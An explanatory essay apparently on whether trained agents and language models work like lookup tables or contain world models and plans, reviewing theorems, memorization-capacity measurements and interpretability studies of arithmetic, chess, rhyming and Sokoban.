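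A table covering every possible goal would be enormous. By Cifuentes's formula, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, and 25 cells and four commands already give roughly $2^{2^{100}}$ goals of depth one. Richens and colleagues state their theorem for agents that are competent at all goals up to a given depth, but point out that the proof needs only a small subset of them. This makes the theorem stronger, since it applies to less capable agents, but it also means that a table of modest size could meet its conditions.

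The table program contains a world model in the sense of the theorem. Its fifteen "downs" followed by six "ups" record the number 0.75, and someone who knows how to read them can use that number to plan a route to a new goal. The table program can't do this itself, because it has no step that uses these rows to work out an answer for a goal that has no row. A search program that stores 0.75 in its map also contains the model, and it can use the number for any goal.

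Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves the policy encodes a model but leaves open whether the agent uses that model to plan. They are less careful when they write that a capable agent "must have learned" the model. If someone filled in a table's rows by comparing the odds for each goal, that person did the learning. The rows could also have come from coin tosses that happened to be right. In that case nobody learned anything, yet an observer who knew that the table was competent could still extract the probabilities from it.

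An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which has the same limit, concerns agents that keep choosing well when someone changes how their environment works and tells them about the change. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates it with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden factor determines which one works. An observer varies the probability of that factor, notes where the agent switches treatment, and solves for the agent's implicit estimate of how well each one works. Levine points out that the theorem leaves open how the agent represents the resulting model internally, and even whether it does.

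Richens and colleagues raise a related complaint against the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. They argue that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller must have a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state. Their own theorem establishes much more, since the observer recovers facts about the environment. It is good evidence that competence at many long goals requires information about the world, but it gives no evidence about the form in which the agent holds that information, which is mostly what the dispute about tables concerns.

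### How much one goal reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the goals in this theorem unnatural and ask how much an agent reveals if it is optimal for just one. Their agent collects rewards that depend on which states it visits, and its policy gives one action for each of $n$ states, chosen from $m$ actions. The observer starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities, so that every possible set of them is equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal then provides exactly

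$$n \log_2 m$$

bits of information about the environment, for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

The proof uses the fact that swapping what two actions do in some state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is optimal. By this symmetry, each of the $m^n$ policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of $m^n$.

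With 25 states and four actions, this comes to 50 bits. A table with one two-bit entry per state also takes 50 bits to store, so every bit of the optimal table carries information about the environment. A table of 25 random moves is the same size but gives an observer no such information, because its entries weren't chosen to be right for this environment. Fifty bits is also very little compared with a full world model, which in this setting consists of 2,400 probabilities. An agent can therefore be perfect at one task even though an observer could learn only a small part of how its world works from its policy. Like Richens and colleagues, Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how the agent stores the information.

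### Random choices and patchy competence

Other work from 2026 weakens the assumptions about the agent. The original theorem covered only agents that never randomize and can always see which state they are in. Cifuentes extends it to agents that randomize, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to pick between the two options would always have at least half the best possible chance of achieving the goal, and an observer would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that an observer can recover the probabilities using much simpler goals, with only two sequences to choose between.

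The result extends to agents that can't see everything. Even if all states look the same, so that the walker never knows where it is, a competent walker's choices still reveal the transition probabilities. This is because the goals refer to the real states and have no deadline, so the walker can achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick. Competence at these goals is therefore less like ordinary competence than one might assume.

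Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent is equally reliable at every goal. They consider agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone, without randomizing. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any $\delta$ below 1 it misses the required standard on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. A real agent is more likely to be competent at some goals but not others.

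They therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition's probability. If the agent does well enough on these goals to be certified, the error in the estimate scales as $1/n$ plus a term that depends on $\delta$. In one comparison at $n = 100$, their limit on the error was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the original theorem. However, certification requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so the method is better suited to auditing an agent in a simulator than to learning about an unfamiliar world from the agent's behaviour.

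Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer who assumes the agent is competent without checking might accept that false model.

In a maze with 625 cells, the agents consistently fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions. When a pen and paper were at uncertified transitions instead, the agents often got stuck going in circles. These agents planned with explicit maps built from limited experience, so the experiment tests the certificates but can't show whether agents without built-in maps would acquire maps. A table with rows for only part of the maze could also earn certificates for that part, since the method examines only the agent's choices.

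## What separates trained networks from tables

An observer can't tell from an agent's choices alone how it stores what it knows. With a trained network, researchers can also record the numbers it computes on the way to an answer and change them while it runs. Applying Block's argument to language models requires this kind of evidence. He held that a machine that only retrieves its replies has no intelligence, however well it converses, and some critics think language models are such machines.

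### Language models as Blockheads

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* sets out the critics' case. GPT-4 probably trained on trillions of tokens, including conversations among hundreds of millions of people, so it may have seen close matches for many of the questions people later asked it. Neural networks can also memorize the labels of millions of examples, even when the labels are random and there is no principle to find. If GPT-4 only memorized, it would be like a student who found the answers to a test online and copied them out.

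Millière and Buckner treat this charge as a null hypothesis, an assumption to keep until the evidence rules it out. They think it has been ruled out, because language models can blend patterns from their training text into something new as well as recite it. They also discuss an argument about efficiency. Someone who has to remember 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 can store the list or the rule that these are the prime numbers, and the rule takes less room than a long list. Similarly, keeping track of what a writer believes and intends may take a network less room than storing everything the writer wrote.

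This argument suggests why training might produce something better than a table, but it doesn't show that training did. Test scores don't show it either. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard puzzles about people with false beliefs, but much worse when a researcher changed the puzzles slightly.

*Representation in large language models* describes a more direct test. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, so researchers can leave something out of the training data and test whether the network can still handle it. In one experiment, they trained a network called Othello-GPT on millions of records of the board game Othello, which listed the moves but not the rules or the state of the board. The network learned to make legal moves 99.99% of the time. The researchers then retrained it on data with a quarter of the game tree missing, and it still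 made legal moves 99.98% of the time in tests on ordinary games.

A defender of the table view could reply that the table matches its entries loosely. For example, an English–French table that stores "kitten" could find the right French word for "kitty" because the spellings are close. The paper argues that such a system already does more than retrieve, because it has to represent features of its inputs to compare them. That seems right, and Othello is a stronger example. One different move can turn over many discs and change which moves are legal, so two similar lists of moves may need different replies. Loose matching would work well only if the network compared boards, which it would first have to work out from the moves.

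### How much a network can store

A network has limited room for memorized answers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704 bits.

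A model that predicts a string well can also help to compress it. If the trained model gives a string the probability $P$, a compression program can store the string in about $\log_2(1/P)$ bits. The number of bits memorized is the saving:

$$\text{memorized} = 704 - \log_2 \frac{1}{P}$$

For example, a model that cuts a 704-bit string to 104 bits has memorized 600 bits. As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network). A model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Storing each parameter with twice as many digits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

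Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier estimates as between 2 and 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.78 in a similar test with random labels. These differences are too small to matter for a table of conversations. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* counts 10<sup>400</sup> possible conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits, so even at one bit per conversation it could store fewer than one in 10<sup>387</sup> of them. The 3.6 figure was measured on far smaller models, but it would have to be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude to change the conclusion.

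Large models can't store all their training text. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 7 terabytes, could memorize 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one part in two thousand. When they trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until they ran out of room, then memorized less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. One explanation is that a full model can fit in more only by finding what different passages have in common.

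They also checked whether a model that completes a passage from its training data must have memorized it. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the rest exactly. With enough training data, the models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so the exact completions in those cases were not evidence of retrieval.

A language model is therefore not a table of whole conversations, but it could still contain tables for narrower tasks. There are 501,501 pairs of whole numbers that add up to 1,000 or less, and at ten bits per answer, a table of their sums would take about 5 million bits. That is under 0.02% of what an 8-billion-parameter model could memorize by this estimate. To find out whether a model adds by looking up sums, researchers have to examine how it adds.

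### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. They ran the model on a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the output of one component with the output it had given for a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changed a lot, that component mattered. Researchers call this activation patching. It showed that a small part of the model did almost all the arithmetic, and within that part, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough. (A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes, which is large for some inputs and small for others.)

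Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active in subtraction problems whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even. No single rule gives the answer, but a few together can. As an invented example, suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. All three raise the score of only one number, 158, which is the answer to 226 − 68.

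Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems where that rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both early in training and at the end.

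The researchers call the method a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorization and a proper algorithm. Llama3-8B's mistakes support this description. A table gives a wrong answer when its row is wrong or missing, but when Llama3-8B gave one, plenty of rules usually applied and together gave the right number too little support. The evidence is limited because the researchers chose the types of rule themselves. The models they studied also read a number such as 226 as one token, so the results might not carry over to models that read one digit at a time.

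Later work supports parts of this account. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit, or whether it is even. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which removing arithmetic neurons badly damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities relatively intact.

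### Adding by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, think that similar models do use an algorithm. They studied the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several dials, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. Together these form a helix-like shape. To add two numbers, the model combines their positions on the dials. For 37 + 48, the dial that repeats every 10 starts at 7, moves on 8 places and ends at 5, the last digit of 85. The dial that repeats every 100 shows roughly how large the result is.

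To test this, they gave the model GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21 on average at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the model's entire state for the right number. The helix takes only nine numbers to describe. A polynomial curve with a similar number of terms raised the score by only 3.09.

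A table of sums would also give the new answer if someone replaced one key with another. But the program only checks for a match, so a table works equally well with any code that distinguishes the numbers, whether or not 37 is next to 38. The models also build a helix for the sum itself, and later layers use it to produce the answer. So 37 + 48 and 40 + 45 lead to the same intermediate result, whereas a table of sums has a separate row for each.

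The two accounts may be closer than they sound. A neuron that is active when the result is even could be responding to the two-position dial. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features of this sort but consider them only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix explained the models' behaviour less well on some other tasks, such as division. On either account, the model uses the same machinery for a great many sums.

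Neither account explains how models handle longer numbers, where digits carry from one column to the next. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for these carries in Olmo-3-7B. A simple classifier could read them from the model's internal state. But when Dalton tried to switch a carry from 0 to 1 or back, the best method produced the expected answer in only 12.5% of 64 problems, and another never did. Either the model adds in some other way, since a classifier can read information that a network doesn't use, or the carries take a form that these methods can't change cleanly.

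### Changing a plan to see whether the action changes

The same caution applies to planning. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 270 million parameters on about 15 billion ratings to predict how highly Stockfish would rate each move. The network scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one without searching through later moves. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it had room for about 0.06 bits per rating, so it can't have stored the ratings one by one. But we can't tell from its skill alone whether it looks ahead internally.

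Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in another network, the one that suggests moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they report that, in positions with one clearly best line of play, a small classifier could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy. They also altered what the network had computed about particular squares. Altering this information for the squares of certain later moves harmed its choice of the current move unusually badly.

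The grid table would behave differently in a test like this. An experimenter could reverse the arrow just below the goal, which the walker needs for its eighth step from the bottom left corner. The walker would still make the same first seven moves, because no row of the table affects any other. A search program that found the last step blocked would leave that route before reaching it. If changing what a system has worked out about a later step changes its current move, the system is doing more than reading a stored move for its current situation.

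Language models show a similar dependence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal state already contained the word "rabbit", which it then used to end the line. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model ended the line in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the earlier words in the line also changed to lead up to "green".

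Even this doesn't show that the model searched for its plan. One table could list a rhyme for each word, and another could list a sentence leading up to each rhyme. Changing the rhyme between the two lookups would then change the sentence, even though the system never compared possible rhymes. The experiments with Leela and Claude therefore rule out a single table from inputs to actions more clearly than they rule out a chain of tables.

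Better evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure. They could read its planned directions for moving and pushing boxes from its internal state, and they could make it carry out a different plan by changing that state. The way its plans developed looked like a search working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Extra time to compute before moving also helped the network solve puzzles, whereas it wouldn't improve an answer retrieved from a table.

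This network is recurrent: it feeds its internal state back into itself and can keep working on a problem. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, found signs of planning in another recurrent network, which controls an agent searching for food and water in a simulated world. They had never trained the network to plan, but they could use its internal state to predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead.

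That result is weaker evidence because the researchers read the apparent plan without changing it. The grid walker's position is just as easy to predict from a copy of the arrows, though the table program plans nothing. Millière and Buckner compare this kind of evidence to the ripples from letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but this would not mean that the pond had used the word for anything.

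### Coping with unfamiliar environments

The foraging agent is more impressive in how it handles unfamiliar surroundings. Each time it dies, it restarts in a newly generated world of 96 by 96 squares, with food, water and predators in different places. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that it first explores in loops that return to its starting point, then travels mostly between the patches of food it has found. It prefers patches that it visited recently or that held plenty of food. Agents without a memory did badly and soon died.

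A lookup table can adapt to a changed environment. Suppose a machine has two levers, and only one of them pays. A network with no memory can learn to pull the left lever, but it will keep pulling it after someone swaps the payouts. A recurrent network trained through many swaps can learn to change levers after, say, five failures, even when its weights no longer change. A table with a row for every history of wins and losses would do the same, and so would a one-line rule.

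A trained network can't store a separate entry for every history, as a table would, because there are too many histories. In the foraging world, an agent may live for a thousand steps or more. Even if it could observe only one of two things at each step, there would be $2^{1000}$ possible histories, or about $10^{301}$. Any network that performs well on most of them therefore has to treat many histories alike. The theorem about robust policies has a similar conclusion.

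How much we can conclude from this about a network also depends on how unfamiliar the situation is. Millière and Buckner borrow a scale from the AI researcher François Chollet. At the lowest level, a system handles new cases of tasks it knows. At the next, it handles moderate changes across a wide range of tasks. At the highest, it handles tasks unlike anything it has met. The foraging agent belongs near the bottom, because every world follows the same rules and only the layout is new.

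In a harder test of language models that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers showed GPT-4 the program for a simple text game and asked it to write one about a different everyday task, such as building a campfire. Its program ran in 28% of cases, and in 57% when it could read the error messages and try again. A table could supply a stored program, but it would also need the right correction for each error. In early 2024, Millière and Buckner judged that language models had reached the lowest level and perhaps the middle one. They were describing models that mostly answered immediately, before developers trained them to reason at length.

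### A collection of shallow circuits

A proposal from early 2026 is meant to explain why language models can be so capable yet pursue goals much less relentlessly than many people had expected. In this account, a language model resembles a giant lookup table whose entries are small programs, or circuits, instead of answers. The circuits are shallow, meaning each takes only a limited number of steps in sequence. They overlap in the network's weights, and one circuit can use another's output.

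The fixed length of a forward pass limits the depth of its computation. GPT-3 represents each token with 12,288 numbers. Summing them takes 14 rounds if a machine adds them in pairs and handles all the pairs in a round at once. Each layer needs only a few such operations, so even with about a hundred layers, a pass takes at most several thousand sequential steps, which is a lot for a simple rule but very little for a deep search.

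On this view, the model also chooses among its circuits by a shallow process. That would explain why a model stuck on a problem often seems to try one strategy after another, without learning much from how the last one failed. According to the proposal, this is hopeful for safety, because each circuit is too simple to have dangerous aims of its own. The proposal also includes a guess that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, so thorough training might find and correct nearly all the bad ones.

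Critics thought that much of this went beyond the evidence. One pointed out that enough simple parts in the right arrangement can produce any behaviour, as logic gates do in a computer. Another agreed with the description but added that human thoughts may also come from crude mechanisms that achieve a lot together. A third asked how the proposal could account for structures such as the number helix. That objection is less damaging, because adding two numbers on a helix takes few steps, and a model could contain shallow circuits that capture something general.

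The first objection seems to refute the hopeful conclusion. If one circuit can use another's output, circuits that are harmless separately may cause harm in combination. A quadrillion circuits would form about $5 \times 10^{29}$ pairs, before counting longer chains, and nobody could check them all. The guess of a quadrillion circuits is also hard to reconcile with the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. At that rate, a trillion parameters would hold less than 0.004 bits for each circuit. The model could contain that many circuits only if they were mostly variations on shared parts, and then probably nobody could correct them one at a time.

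The model is also only loosely comparable to a table, because a circuit that adds two numbers works for every pair in its range without storing a separate answer for each. The model does resemble a table in that it selects from ready-made methods and doesn't work out a new one during a forward pass. But Levesque's pamphlet for adding long lists of numbers would also fit that description, and Levesque regards someone who follows it as really adding.

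### Millidge's predictions and models that reason at length

In 2022, Millidge predicted that the fixed length of a forward pass would make it hard for a powerful optimizer to form inside one. The evidence so far mostly supports this. Leela's network can look a few moves ahead in a single pass, so some planning is possible within one. But the clearest example of a network that searches is the Sokoban player, which can repeatedly feed its state back into itself. Language models now get the same benefit by writing out their reasoning, sometimes for thousands of tokens, before they answer. Millidge had already warned that an optimizer might form across several passes.

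The proposal about shallow circuits treats the written token as a bottleneck, because a single token carries only around ten bits from one pass to the next. Critics replied that a later pass can also read internal results from earlier positions, as long as they come from lower layers. This gives the model much more working memory than the written tokens alone. But results can only move up through the layers this way, and once they reach the top layer, the model has to write a token to carry the work further.

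Dalton tested whether the written steps help the model answer. Olmo-3's developers trained it first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that passed an automatic check. Only the final version was significantly more accurate when it reasoned in writing, by 6.2 percentage points, but its gain did not differ significantly from the first version's. The earlier versions also did better when they read the final version's reasoning before answering than when they used reasoning that either of them had written.

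Dalton then stopped the final version from reading parts of its own reasoning. Hiding the sentence that used a carry made little difference, apparently because the model could recover the carry from the previous sentence. When Dalton hid both sentences, the digit in that column changed more often than after hiding two random sentences. Other digits changed too, so the effect was not limited to the carry. A table that stored a complete worked solution for each question would print the same digits whatever happened to its earlier sentences. A table agent keyed on everything written so far could respond to the missing sentences, but only if it had a row for each way someone might alter them.

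Millidge also predicted that amortized systems would stay close to their training data. More computing power would make them better at matching that data but wouldn't take them far beyond it. On this view, it would be useless to ask a future language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to make AI safe. The training data contains only people's guesses about what such a book might say, and a better model would imitate those guesses more accurately.

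This is a reasonable prediction about a system that only imitates a fixed collection of text. But developers with enough computing power can use it to produce new training data, as one reader of Millidge's argument pointed out. The program AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against itself, using search to choose its moves, and its network amortized the results of that search. The network may have stayed close to its training data, but that data didn't come from people. Millière and Buckner note that people now study AlphaZero's strategies to improve their own theories of both games.

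Reinforcement learning does something similar for language models when a program can check their answers. The model tries many lines of reasoning, and training makes those that lead to correct answers more likely, including some that no person wrote. During use, the model can also test a first idea and drop it if it fails. Neither process fits a system that only reproduces its data, so Millidge's prediction is now a weak guide to what such models will do in unfamiliar situations.
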